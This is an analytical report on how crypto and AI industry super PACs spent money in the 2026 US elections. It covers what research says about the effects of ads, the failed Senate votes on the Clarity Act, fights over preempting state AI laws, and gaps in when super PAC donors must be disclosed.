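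One of their examples is a pair of rural Illinois counties, Fayette and Shelby, with about 22,000 people each. Fayette gets its television from St Louis, whose stations also serve Missouri, a closely fought state in 2008. Those stations showed thousands of presidential ads in the last 60 days of the campaign, while stations in Shelby's market showed fewer than twenty.

Across all the pairs, when the average adult saw about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other, the gap between the candidates moved by about half a percentage point. Between neighbouring counties, the total amount of advertising had almost no effect on how many people voted. In a simple comparison of all counties, heavier advertising would have appeared to raise turnout by about two points, largely because campaigns advertise most where people were going to vote anyway.

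Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, used the same approach for other offices, covering more than 4,500 races from 2000 to 2018. They counted how many more times one side's ads aired than the other's in the last two months of the campaign, including ads from outside groups. The ranges in the table come from two versions of the analysis, one using all counties and one using only neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a TV market border.

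| Office | Gain in vote share from 100 more airings than the opponent | Cost of one extra vote, at 2016 ad prices |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02 to 0.03 points | $365 |
| Senate | 0.04 to 0.06 points | $200 |
| Governor | 0.06 to 0.09 points | $125 |
| House | 0.08 to 0.09 points | not estimated |
| State attorney general | 0.19 to 0.26 points | not estimated |
| State treasurer | 0.34 to 0.35 points | not estimated |

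Ads seem to matter more for lower offices because voters know less about the candidates. In surveys from 2006 to 2018, 47 per cent of people could not say how liberal or conservative their House candidates were, compared with 15 per cent for presidential candidates. Many viewers may first learn about a House candidate from an ad.

The two studies disagree about how the ads work. Sides and colleagues found that the ads mostly changed people's opinions of the candidates. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that much of the effect came from changing which party's supporters voted, while total turnout stayed the same. If Sides and colleagues are right, groups like Fairshake have more to gain from advertising in primaries, where many candidates are little known and nearly all the voters belong to one party.

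### What field experiments found

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) reached a more sceptical conclusion by combining 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. In the new experiments, canvassers from a political organisation gave some voters a message about the candidates and others an unrelated message, and surveys then compared the two groups.

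"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" gives zero as its best estimate of how much campaign contact and advertising change people's votes in a general election. Contacting voters many months before the election did change minds, but the effect faded, and the same methods usually stopped working as election day approached. Poor canvassing doesn't explain this, because the organisation that did the canvassing had persuaded voters in a 2015 primary.

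Most of the experiments tested letters, phone calls and doorstep conversations. Kalla and Broockman guessed that television ads also had no effect, but they had less evidence about those. Their results are also compatible with a small effect, which they put at no more than one voter persuaded for every 175 contacted, or just under 0.6 percentage points. By Sides and colleagues' figures, a Senate candidate would need at least 1,000 more airings than the opponent to gain that much.

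Vavreck told The New Republic that the effects of advertising are "small and go away quickly", though large enough to matter in a close race. Spenkuch and Toniatti describe an experiment during the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas in which the effect of an ad campaign had almost disappeared within two weeks. Sides and colleagues found that ads shown in the summer had no effect on results in November.

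This makes some of the spending against Alex Bores look badly timed. Think Big had spent $1.1 million four months before the primary, and any effect had probably worn off by the time people voted. Jobs and Democracy timed its spending much better, with most of it in the last two weeks, but Bores still lost.

### Why primaries may be different

In a general election, most voters choose by party. A Republican will usually vote for the Republican candidate even without having heard of them. In a primary, the candidates all belong to the same party, so voters need another way to choose, and an ad can provide one. Kalla and Broockman found clear effects in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, which have no party labels.

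The Houston contest between Al Green and Christian Menefee is a good example because both were sitting Democratic members of Congress. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in May that Fairshake's Democratic arm had spent $1.8 million on broadcast ads and more than $350,000 on mail for Menefee in the runoff. In one ad, the group asked voters to "pass the torch" to him, which drew attention to the age gap, one of the few differences any voter could see.

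Outside groups also face less competition in primaries, where the parties' main super PACs rarely spend large sums, as Axios pointed out.

The research on primaries is not settled. In *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections*, Bird and Peress (2025) used surveys of more than 800,000 people from 2000 to 2016 to study viewers who saw ads meant for a neighbouring state that was about to vote. In an even race between two candidates, ten extra positive ads per person raised a candidate's support by 1.7 to 3 points. They concluded that ads were no more effective in primaries than in general elections, and perhaps somewhat less.

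That conclusion depends on which general election study is used for the comparison. Bird and Peress relied mainly on two that found large effects. Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate works out to about 0.1 percentage points of vote share for ten ads, which would make primary ads more than ten times as effective as general election ads. The figures aren't fully comparable, since one study used polls and the other used vote counts. Presidential primaries also get far more news coverage than House primaries, so ads in House primaries have less to compete with.

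Bird and Peress also found that attack ads hurt only candidates who were already high in the polls. Candidates with little support usually gained when a rival attacked them, apparently because the attack made them look like serious contenders. This gives some support to the argument that Leading the Future helped Bores by attacking him when he was polling in single digits. But the finding also suggests that the later ads could have hurt him, because by then he was one of the leading candidates.

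### Does it matter that the money comes from a super PAC?

Most studies of political ads combine those from candidates, parties and outside groups. *The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on US Elections* (Cox, 2024) separates them. It uses changes in donors' incomes, which affect how much a committee can spend but are unrelated to the quality of its candidate. It then uses a statistical model to estimate how the congressional elections of 2010 to 2018 would have gone without super PACs.

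Cox found that super PACs had only a modest effect overall because both parties had them and their spending largely cancelled out. When he simulated banning only one party's super PACs, the results became lopsided, so a group could still hurt its side if it stopped spending while the other side continued.

In general elections, super PAC money had about a third of the effect of the candidates' own money, although the margin of error is wide. Candidates pay lower advertising rates, and their ads are more likely to fit the rest of the campaign. But outside groups may have an advantage with attack ads. Earlier research cited by Bird and Peress found that voters are less likely to blame a candidate for an attack ad if an independent group pays for it.

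Cox found that super PAC spending in Republican primaries was almost as effective as spending by the candidates, but could not distinguish its effect from zero in Democratic primaries. The 2026 results only partly fit this pattern. Crypto groups' most expensive primary defeat was in a Democratic race, but they also backed the winners of several other Democratic primaries.

None of this research covers 2026, and no published study seems to have measured Fairshake's effect on vote shares in any year. Ferguson, Chen and colleagues studied how House Democrats voted on crypto bills, not how the public voted in elections. Goodliffe and Herrnson write in *The Impact of Organizational Characteristics on Super PAC Spending in Congressional Elections* that super PACs in general have had "little systematic study".

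The older estimates are also based on broadcast television, but campaigns have been shifting their money to streaming services and online ads. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) puts the streaming and online share of campaign and PAC media spending at 36 per cent in 2024, up from 27 per cent in 2020.

### What the estimates imply for Ohio

At Sides and colleagues' figure of $200 a vote, the $64 million that crypto groups spent on the Ohio Senate race could have gained Jon Husted roughly 320,000 votes. About 4 million people vote in an Ohio midterm, so that would be about 8% of the vote.

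This is implausibly high. It assumes that all the money bought broadcast ads in the last two months, that ads still cost what they did in 2016, and that Sherrod Brown's side bought no ads in reply. It also assumes that the last ad works as well as the first, but Sides and colleagues found some signs of diminishing returns at very high levels of advertising.

More cautious assumptions give a much smaller estimate. If half the money, $32 million, went to broadcast ads in the last two months, and Brown's side matched three-quarters of them, $8 million worth would be unmatched. If ad prices have doubled since 2016, that $8 million buys what $4 million bought then, or about 20,000 votes. Husted's share would rise by half a point, and if all those voters would otherwise have chosen Brown, Brown's lead would shrink by one point.

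These assumptions are guesses, and changing them could easily double or halve the estimate. The most important one is how much advertising Brown's side bought, which we can't work out from the crypto groups' spending totals. Brown won decisively, so an effect of around 20,000 votes would not have changed the result.

Ads should have more effect in a House race. Wesleyan Media Project's *Groups account for over 60 percent of spending* reports that just over $5 million bought about 8,500 airings in a 2025 special election in Tennessee, or roughly $590 each. At that price, the $1.9 million that crypto groups spent to help Bryan Steil, who lost his race in Wisconsin, would have bought about 3,200 airings. If they all ran in one television market in the last two months and no one ran ads against them, they would have added between 2.5 and 3 points to Steil's vote. The true effect was probably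 much smaller, because both parties tend to advertise heavily in competitive House districts.

### Was there a backlash?

Some people think the AI money cost candidates votes. Two organisers from the campaign group Make the Road Action argued this in *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, published by In These Times. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres had helped Democrats win, while well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

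Disliking AI is different from punishing a candidate for AI groups' spending. A voter who is worried about electricity bills might oppose a candidate who supports data centres without knowing or caring who paid for the candidate's ads.

There is plenty of evidence that people disliked AI, or at least the data centres it needs. In an April poll for Politico, reported by crypto.news, 44 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. (The pollster, Public First, appears to have no connection with the super PAC network.) The In These Times article cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 56 per cent of voters named data centres as a key issue in their vote for Congress. Make the Road Action surveyed voters in part of Pennsylvania and found that more than 77 per cent were worried about the growth of data centres. That survey is weaker evidence, because the group campaigns on the issue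 and chose an area where many data centres are being built.

The 56 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the Blue Rose Research survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. People may care more about a data centre near their home than about AI in general. They may also be more likely to call an issue important when a pollster asks about it by name than when it is one item on a long list.

The local ballot measures are better evidence than the polls because people voted on data centres directly, with no candidate or party label to influence them. Voters went against data centres in 40 of the 41 measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*). These votes don't show what the whole country thinks of data centres, since a measure usually reaches the ballot only where people are already fighting over a project. They also don't show how voters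 felt about super PACs.

There is much less evidence that voters reacted to the spending. Only 3 per cent of people in the Politico poll recognised the name of Fairshake, the largest of the crypto and AI networks. If the AI groups were equally obscure, voters could hardly have punished candidates for the groups' support unless somebody told them about it.

Some candidates did tell voters about the super PACs. Doug Fiefia's win in Utah is useful evidence because it came in a Republican primary, so a swing to the Democrats can't explain it. But his AI bill may have mattered to voters as much as his attacks on super PACs. In South Carolina, the nickname "Data Center Darline" was mainly an attack on data centres.

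The In These Times article also cites Will Lawrence, a Democrat who won a House seat in Michigan on a platform of holding AI companies accountable. His Republican opponent, Tom Barrett, had taken donations from technology executives and voted to stop states from regulating AI. Voters could have objected to the donations, the vote or Barrett's party. The district is so closely divided that in 2026 he might have lost because of his party alone.

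The same article says that about half of the incumbents who took money from the data company Palantir lost. Without a comparison with similar incumbents who took none, this doesn't show that the money hurt them. If most of the recipients were Republicans in competitive seats, many would have lost anyway. Voters may also see donations to candidates differently from a super PAC's ads.

A proper test would show the same ad to two randomly chosen groups of voters and tell only one group who paid for it. Researchers could also check whether candidates backed by AI groups did worse than similar candidates without that backing. Neither kind of study seems to have appeared yet for 2026.

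So far, much of the case for a backlash depends on what people in politics believed. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". In These Times reported that Leading the Future cut its spending before the election because it feared its support would hurt candidates. If so, the network believed there was a backlash, but political strategists often misjudge voters.

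Sam Altman's remark in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working is similar evidence. Altman presumably knew more than most people about how the spending was going. But he made the remark before the general election, and OpenAI had reasons to distance itself from Greg Brockman's donations. The money could also have failed without any backlash. In Manhattan, the AI networks spent more than $23 million supporting and opposing the same candidate, so at least one of them was bound not to get the result it wanted.

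## Has the money changed what lawmakers do?

Super PAC money could affect policy even if the ads move very few voters, because politicians have to decide how to respond before anyone knows whether the ads will work. A group can help elect people who already agree with it. Its donors can get more of a lawmaker's time than other people. It can also deter opponents, who keep quiet or change their vote to avoid becoming the next target.

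The effect of electing allies is the easiest to check. In 2024 Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network, helped Bernie Moreno unseat Sherrod Brown, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee. But Republicans won 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so they would have taken over the committee even if Brown had won. Fairshake's $40.1 million campaign gained the industry at most one friendly vote and a defeat that could serve as a warning to other politicians.

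Influence through access is harder to see because meetings are private and the result may be a single clause. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that the Clarity Act, the crypto industry's main bill, ran to more than 600 pages. A donor who changed no votes might still have got a useful definition into the text.

### Why a threat can be cheap

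Suppose a senator has no strong opinion about crypto, and neither do most voters in the state. Opposing the industry gains the senator almost nothing. If there is even a one in twenty chance that doing so will bring $10 million of attack ads, going along with the industry looks like the safer choice. The senator only has to believe that such ads might work.

A super PAC can worry every member of Congress at once with the same $10 million, because it spends the money only against those who defy it. If they all gave in, it would never have to spend the money, so heavy spending can be a sign that the threat has failed. To make the threat believable, the super PAC needs a large fund and a few well-known defeats of candidates it opposed, such as Katie Porter in California.

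Deterrence is very hard to measure because we would need to know how a lawmaker would have voted without the threat of super PAC spending. There is no record of the bills that legislators decided not to write, and few politicians will admit that a donor frightened them. For these reasons, nobody can establish why Jon Tester voted for a crypto measure in 2024.

Voting as a bloc also gives a party's members some protection from the threat, because a group can make an example of one senator but can't afford to do that to 47.

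### The Clarity Act as a test

The Clarity Act forced lawmakers to take a public position on something the industry badly wanted. It went through four important votes:

| Vote | Date | Result | Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, final passage | 17 July 2025 | 294 to 134 | 78 |
| Senate Agriculture Committee | 29 January 2026 | Advanced | None |
| Senate Banking Committee | 14 May 2026 | 15 to 9 | 2 |
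| Full Senate, motion to move towards debate | 15 September 2026 | 49 to 50, with 60 needed | None |

The 216 non-Democrats who voted yes in the House were just enough to pass the bill by themselves. The Democrats whom Fairshake had helped elect enlarged the majority but didn't decide the outcome, so the vote was less of a success for the industry's strategy of supporting both parties than it looks.

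Democratic support had grown by only seven votes since May 2024, when 71 House Democrats voted for an earlier bill with similar aims. Fairshake did most of its spending for that year's elections after that vote. Seven votes is a small increase given the $132.9 million that crypto super PACs spent on the 2024 cycle. Some of the 71 may already have feared the super PACs, since Porter had lost two months earlier. The membership of the House had also changed between the two votes.

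Two Senate committees had to approve the bill. Fortune (2026) reported that the Agriculture Committee, which oversees the commodities regulator, advanced its version with only Republican support. Coin Insider's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Clarity Act 15-9 in Bipartisan Vote* reported that two Democrats joined all the Republicans on that committee, but that the bill would need at least seven Democrats on the Senate floor. One of the two was Ruben Gallego of Arizona, whose 2024 race Fairshake had spent about $10 million on.

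Senate rules let a minority block most bills unless 60 senators vote to move forward. *Crypto Democrats Are Ghosting the Industry* (Davis-Diver, 2026) reported that Republican leaders wanted a vote in early August, but Democrats delayed it until after the summer break. When the vote came on 15 September, the motion failed to win even a simple majority.

Four Republicans voted no: Thom Tillis of North Carolina, Jerry Moran of Kansas, Susan Collins of Maine and Josh Hawley of Missouri. Tillis's vote was procedural, according to *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026). Senators must usually have voted with the winning side to ask for another vote, so a supporter of a failing bill sometimes switches to no at the end. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) says all the Democrats also opposed the motion, but that would make 51 votes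 against it and there were only 50, so one Democrat was probably absent.

### What blocked it

The other three Republicans worried that the bill would reduce lending by community banks. But the motion failed because the Democrats refused to support it. Even if all four Republicans had voted yes, it would have had only 53 votes.

Their main public objection was to President Trump's crypto businesses. Sledge (2026) reports in *Crypto Darling Gillibrand’s 11th-Hour Flip-Flop Helps Block Trump Crypto Bill* that Trump made $1.4 billion from crypto in 2025, and that critics expected the bill to help him make more. An earlier draft would have barred officials, including the president, from issuing or sponsoring crypto assets, but only the Justice Department, which answers to the president, could have enforced the ban. The final offer would also have let state attorneys general bring some cases,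 according to *CLARITY Act Dies 49-50 in the Senate* (2026), from the trade site CryptoDesk. Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, said the new text still had "a whole lot of loopholes".

The two parties disagree about whether a deal was close. Gallego accused Republican leaders of forcing the vote while negotiators were making progress. Cynthia Lummis, the Wyoming Republican who led work on the bill, said the Democrats had kept adding demands. CryptoDesk reports that the bill's sponsors had accepted more than 120 Democratic requests.

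Kirsten Gillibrand's behaviour shows how strong the pressures were on both sides. Gillibrand, a New York Democrat and longtime supporter of crypto, led the committee that works to elect Democratic senators. Hours before the vote, she was privately urging colleagues to let the bill advance, but she then voted against it. In July, *Trump's Crypto Corruption Puts Centrist Democrats in Bind* (Sledge, 2026) described moderate Democrats as torn between stopping Trump's dealings and keeping crypto donations. None of them voted for the bill the donors backed in September.

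### Did Fairshake's friends vote for it?

The senators Fairshake had backed were divided along party lines. Moreno voted yes, as did Jon Husted of Ohio and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, two Republicans Fairshake supported in 2026. But so did 46 other Republicans, most of whom had received little or no help from Fairshake. Gallego voted no. No Democrat voted yes, so neither did Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, on whom Fairshake had also spent about $10 million.

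Gallego is the most useful case because he supported the bill in committee in May and opposed it on the floor in September, although the amount Fairshake had spent on him had not changed. Party pressure and the unfinished dispute over ethics must explain more of the change than gratitude to Fairshake or fear of it. A committee vote is also less of a commitment, since a senator can vote to keep a bill moving while hoping to change it later.

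The threat didn't work on the senators with the most to lose, either. Davis-Diver points out that neither Collins nor Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, supported the motion, though both were running in competitive states that autumn. Fairshake then stayed out of both races and concentrated its Senate money on the general elections in Ohio and Nebraska. Other lawmakers could have concluded that defying the industry seven weeks before an election might bring no punishment.

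Davis-Diver's conclusion that most of the industry's threats are empty goes a little too far. Democrats spent more than a year negotiating a bill that many of their voters disliked, and Fairshake's fund may be one reason they kept negotiating. A threat could be strong enough to make senators negotiate but too weak to make them accept the result. However, Republicans controlled the Senate's agenda and the presidency, so Democrats had good reasons to negotiate even without the threat.

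The GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, is a good comparison because it went through the same Senate a year earlier. It also failed at first, by 48 votes to 49 on 8 May 2025, according to CongressDocket's *Motion to Invoke Cloture* (2025). Less than two weeks later it advanced 66 to 32. A later version won another procedural vote 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour, according to American Banker's *Senate stablecoin bill passes a key procedural vote*.

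Fairshake had an enormous fund during both fights, so its money alone can't explain why one bill recovered and the other didn't. The stablecoin bill was narrower, and senators voted on it long before the midterms. By September 2026, the election was near, estimates of Trump's profits had grown, and Democrats might get to write their own bill in January.

Fairshake's defeats in November can't explain the vote, because the senators defied it before then, while its best-known victory, over Brown, still stood. White argues that much of the crypto super PACs' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that the election results have weakened it. If so, the industry will have a harder time in the next Congress, although it still has money to spend.

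The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress* (2026) shows no further vote on the bill by 1 December. Lummis said "It's over" after the September vote but was promoting the bill again in November. The bill will expire on 3 January 2027 if the Senate doesn't pass it first, according to Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026). House Democrats are reportedly discussing a broader bill based partly on investor protections proposed by Maxine Waters, a longtime critic of the industry. The companies could end up with a federal crypto law they like less than the current bill.

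### State AI laws

The AI industry suffered the worst defeat of its campaign to override state laws before its largest super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a large tax and spending bill, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it. Fewer senators opposed the idea than the vote suggests, because some supporters, including Ted Cruz, voted with the majority after a compromise failed.

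This vote helps explain why donors wanted AI super PACs, but it can't show whether those PACs influence Congress, because the main ones didn't exist yet.

House Republican leaders tried again late in 2025, hoping to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. They dropped the plan because members of both parties opposed it. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. It also put some states' federal broadband money at risk. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed a judge to block such laws or Congress to override them.

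In 2026 negotiators moved towards trading preemption of state laws for federal rules, but by 1 December the Senate had not voted on either the House's June draft or its own stricter September draft.

The Senate did vote on a related bill, which dealt with how to recover the cost of grid upgrades for very large electricity users, including data centres. On 30 September, 57 senators voted to take up the bill and 43 voted against, leaving it three votes short of the 60 it needed. The voting record doesn't include senators' reasons, and opponents could have had many that were unrelated to AI donors. But the vote does show that blocking a law in the Senate is much easier than passing one. A group that wants no federal AI rules needs only 41 senators on its side, while one that wants to replace state laws with a national standard needs 60.

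States kept passing AI laws. Moore reports that 38 states enacted them in 2025 and that more safety bills were advancing in 2026. Many of the laws were narrower than California's SB 53, covering subjects such as deepfake videos or requiring chatbots to identify themselves. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order and a month after Leading the Future announced its campaign against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores.

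Hochul had first negotiated a weaker version of the bill. The industry's money may have contributed to this, as may ordinary lobbying, fear of a lawsuit from the federal government, or a wish to match California's law. It is impossible to tell from the final text which of these mattered.

The tougher federal drafts are equally hard to interpret. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, could claim some credit for them. But lawmakers had other reasons to demand more from AI companies, since AI agents had broken into real computer systems that year and polls showed wide support for regulation.

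### Gifts to the president's super PAC

Crypto and AI donors also gave to MAGA Inc., the super PAC allied with Trump. Its 2025 filings list $30 million from Crypto.com's parent company and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. The Brockmans gave another $25 million to Leading the Future. Other donors to MAGA Inc. include the crypto exchange Gemini, its founders Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, Elon Musk of xAI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

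Trump can't run for president again, so these gifts make more sense as support for his allies or a way to stay on good terms with him. Daniel Weiner of the Brennan Center, a research group that favours campaign finance limits, told Moore that MAGA Inc.'s independence from Trump is "purely a legal fiction". Donors who want a friendlier regulator may need to persuade only the president, who nominates the people in charge, rather than the 60 senators needed to pass a law.

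Regulators did become friendlier to crypto. The SEC took an aggressive approach to the industry under President Biden, NPR notes, but its chair under Trump is Paul Atkins, a former adviser to the industry. This doesn't show that the donors' 2025 gifts to MAGA Inc. caused the change, because Trump had already promised in July 2024 to fire Biden's SEC chair and had his own crypto businesses to consider.

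Trump's position on AI policy also came before the Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. He called for a single federal standard in July 2025, so the gift can't have created that position. It could have helped to keep him interested or got the Brockmans a hearing on the details, but no public evidence shows that it did.

The SEC and CFTC continued to write crypto rules after the Clarity Act stalled. The SEC had proposed a regulation that would let crypto projects raise money without immediately facing full registration requirements, and it was moving towards allowing companies to trade a narrow class of securities as blockchain tokens. Michael Selig, chair of the CFTC, had told staff to draft rules for crypto markets. According to CryptoDesk, this work was already under way on the day of the Senate vote, so it wasn't simply a response to the defeat.

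The industry can get part of what it wanted from the agencies, but their rules are less secure than a law. As PYMNTS points out, future administrations or courts could change them. The agencies also can't give themselves powers that only Congress can grant. These limits are one reason the companies spent so heavily on Congress even while the president was on their side.

### What research on donations has found

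Most research on money and policy is about legally capped contributions to candidates. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of how contributions affected congressional votes. In roughly three-quarters of the cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to move votes in the opposite direction from the one expected. The paper's own analysis found that a legislator's party, beliefs and constituents explained voting much better than donations did.

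Government decisions are worth vast sums to companies, so if donations could buy them, companies should give far more than they do. In "Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?", Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most donors give for much the same reasons people take part in politics in other ways, and that money has little influence on legislation.

Some later work disagrees. In *How Much Can the U.S. Congress Resist Political Money?*, Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen (2020) studied House Democrats who had supported the Dodd-Frank Act, the main banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. For every $100,000 these members received from the financial industry, the odds that they would later vote to weaken the law rose by nearly 14 per cent. Studying members who changed their position is better than just counting the industry's supporters and opponents. But bankers may have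 given more to members they could see were already wavering, which would make the money look more persuasive than it was.

An experiment avoids this problem by randomising what lawmakers' offices know. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its members. All the attendees were campaign donors, but the organisation told only some offices this and described the attendees to the others as local constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the office knew the attendees were donors.

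The experiment is strong evidence that donors get better access. It measured only who came to the meetings, so it doesn't show whether the meetings changed policy.

In *Quid Pro Quo?*, Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020) tested whether companies benefit financially from supporting winning candidates. They compared companies whose political committees had supported narrow winners with companies whose committees had supported narrow losers. Since luck plays a large part in very close races, the two groups should be similar in other ways. The winners' donors did not gain on the stock market, although they should have if having a friend in office were valuable. A second test, using changes in the expected results of Senate races, also found no benefit. The study could rule out even fairly modest gains for the average company, but not large favours for a few.

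### Are super PACs different?

These results are hard to apply to super PACs. An ordinary PAC can give a candidate no more than $5,000 per election, and Fairshake spent about 2,000 times that much on each of Slotkin and Gallego. Even if a $5,000 contribution is too small to affect a lawmaker's behaviour, spending on that scale could still do so.

A candidate can spend a contribution on whatever the campaign needs. A super PAC keeps control of its money and may spend it badly, so each dollar is probably worth less to the candidate it helps. But a super PAC can also attack candidates, while a contribution can only reward them or be withheld if the donor is unhappy.

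The access experiment is probably the most applicable to super PACs. An office that makes time for people who have given modest amounts to campaigns is very unlikely to turn away someone who controls a $190 million fund. Candidates can't legally coordinate with a super PAC's managers on its ads, but they can meet its donors to talk about a bill.

Fowler and colleagues' results are harder to apply here. They measured whether a company gained when its preferred candidate won. A crypto law would benefit companies whether or not they paid for ads, and Fairshake might gain from frightening a senator whose race it never entered. Comparing donors to winners with donors to losers could easily miss both effects.

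The stakes are also unusually high for the size of the industry. On the day the Clarity Act failed, the total value of crypto tokens fell by about 4 per cent, according to CryptoDesk, or roughly $100 billion. The crypto super PACs' $170 million is less than a five-hundredth of that. Some of the fall only reversed the previous day's rise, and crypto prices move for many reasons. But for companies with large holdings of tokens, spending on elections could make sense even if it raised the bill's chance of passing only slightly.

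Because senators serve staggered six-year terms, a direct test of deterrence would compare those who face voters soon with similar senators who don't. The threat of attack ads should matter more to the first group. The September vote doesn't help test this, because Ossoff, who was up for election in November, withheld his support, and so did Gallego and Slotkin, who don't face voters until 2030.

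## How much must be disclosed, and can the spending be limited?

Super PACs must name their donors, but often they don't have to until after the vote. They must report large ad purchases within a day or two, but have longer to report donations. In an election year, a super PAC that files quarterly names its donors in mid-April, mid-July and mid-October, and files an extra report before any primary in which it is active. A super PAC that files monthly does so on the 20th, covering the previous month.

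Pre-election reports don't fill the gap, because they cover only money received up to 20 days before the vote. In 2026 the last reports before the general election covered money received through 14 October, and the next were due on 3 December. ProPublica's *Think Big America Pac*, a record of an unrelated committee with a similar name, shows the same pattern in 2024, with one report filed on 24 October and the next on 5 December. A donor who gave a super PAC $25 million on 15 October 2026 could have paid for three weeks of ads and stayed anonymous until a month after the election.

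| Election in 2026 | Committee | Money the public could not trace before the vote | Date of the donor report |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina primary, 3 March | Jobs and Democracy | Gifts after 11 February | Mid-April |
| Pennsylvania primary, 19 May | Lead Left PAC | All of it | 20 June |
| Manhattan primary, 23 June | Jobs and Democracy | Gifts after 3 June | Mid-July |
| General election, 3 November | Any super PAC | Gifts after 14 October | 3 December |

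Lead Left, a super PAC with no known link to crypto or AI, shows how far a committee can delay disclosure. It appeared in the spring and spent more than $2 million, mostly to support progressive candidates in Democratic primaries in Pennsylvania, Nebraska and Texas, according to NOTUS's *Watchdog Files Federal Complaint Over Liberal-Backing Super PAC With Republican Ties*. Voters in those primaries couldn't look up its donors. Filings on 20 June showed that the money came from a nonprofit linked to Kevin McCarthy, the former Republican House Speaker, as IBTimes UK's *A McCarthy-Linked Nonprofit Quietly Bankrolled 'Liberal' Pop-Up PACs* (2026) reported. The apparent aim was to give Republicans weaker opponents in November. The Campaign Legal Center, which filed a complaint about the group's payments, accepts that timing donations this way is legal.

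Public First, the AI network that wants stronger safeguards, also spent money before it named donors. By mid-April its three super PACs had reported spending $3.48 million, but their filings showed a single gift of $50,000, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. The network's first large transfers are dated 17 February, six days too late to appear in the report due before the North Carolina primary. The timing may have been a coincidence. After the Manhattan primary, Citation Needed's page for the network still listed $16 million spent by its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, but $2.9 million raised.

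### Where Public First's money came from

Later reports disclosed the amounts but not the original donors. Public First Action, the nonprofit that heads the network, gave a total of $24.3 million: $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to the Republican arm, Defending Our Values, and $1 million to the super PAC Public First. The filings give the date and amount of each transfer and name only the nonprofit as its source.

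The money behind the super PAC called Public First is easier to trace because most of it came from named people. About $3.2 million came from Anthropic's staff, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Koltai found that $4 million of the super PAC's $4.4 million in payments went to Jobs and Democracy. Money from Anthropic's employees therefore helped pay for election ads. This is legal because employees may give as individuals even when their employer may not.

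Trackers can obscure this distinction because they often group gifts by the donor's employer. Citation Needed's list of top donors shows $3,154,900 under "Anthropic PBC", although the gifts came from six employees. It also lists $500,000 under the University of California, almost certainly from Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley whom Transformer identified as the network's largest disclosed individual donor in April.

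Anthropic says its own $40 million, given in two donations, cannot pay for attempts to influence an election at any level of government. It did not mention this restriction when it announced the first donation in February, and several news organisations, including Transformer, reported or assumed that the money would pay for campaign ads. Anthropic disclosed the restriction in April, after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political donations by government contractors. When it announced the second donation in July, it wrote that the restriction applied to both.

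The company had good reason to be careful about that ban, because the Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*. A contractor can't lawfully earmark money for a super PAC through a nonprofit, but outsiders can rarely prove that anyone has done so. Penalties are also small. The FEC once fined a contractor $56,000 for giving $300,000 to a super PAC.

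Public First Action confirms that Anthropic's money is restricted to public education, but it declines to discuss its other donors. Its co-founder Brad Carson has said they include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's office website.

The published figures are consistent with both organisations' statements. By the end of June, Public First Action had announced more than $80 million in funding, including $20 million from Anthropic. The remaining $60 million or more is over twice the $24.3 million in transfers. If everyone kept to the condition, donors whom the public can't identify supplied all $24.3 million. But no filing shows whose donations funded the transfers, so outsiders have to rely on the two organisations' statements.

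Even if the condition held, Anthropic's gifts could have helped the election campaign indirectly. Suppose a nonprofit needs $20 million for policy work and wants to spend another $20 million on elections. If a restricted gift pays for the policy work, the nonprofit can spend its other donors' money on elections. By increasing total spending, the gift can also raise the limit on political spending. Politics can't be the main activity of a 501(c)(4), which lawyers usually take to mean that political spending must stay below half of the group's total. A nonprofit that spends $60 million could put just under $30 million into politics, and one that spends $100 million just under $50 million. Public First Action's transfers would fit under either limit, so it may not have needed the extra room.

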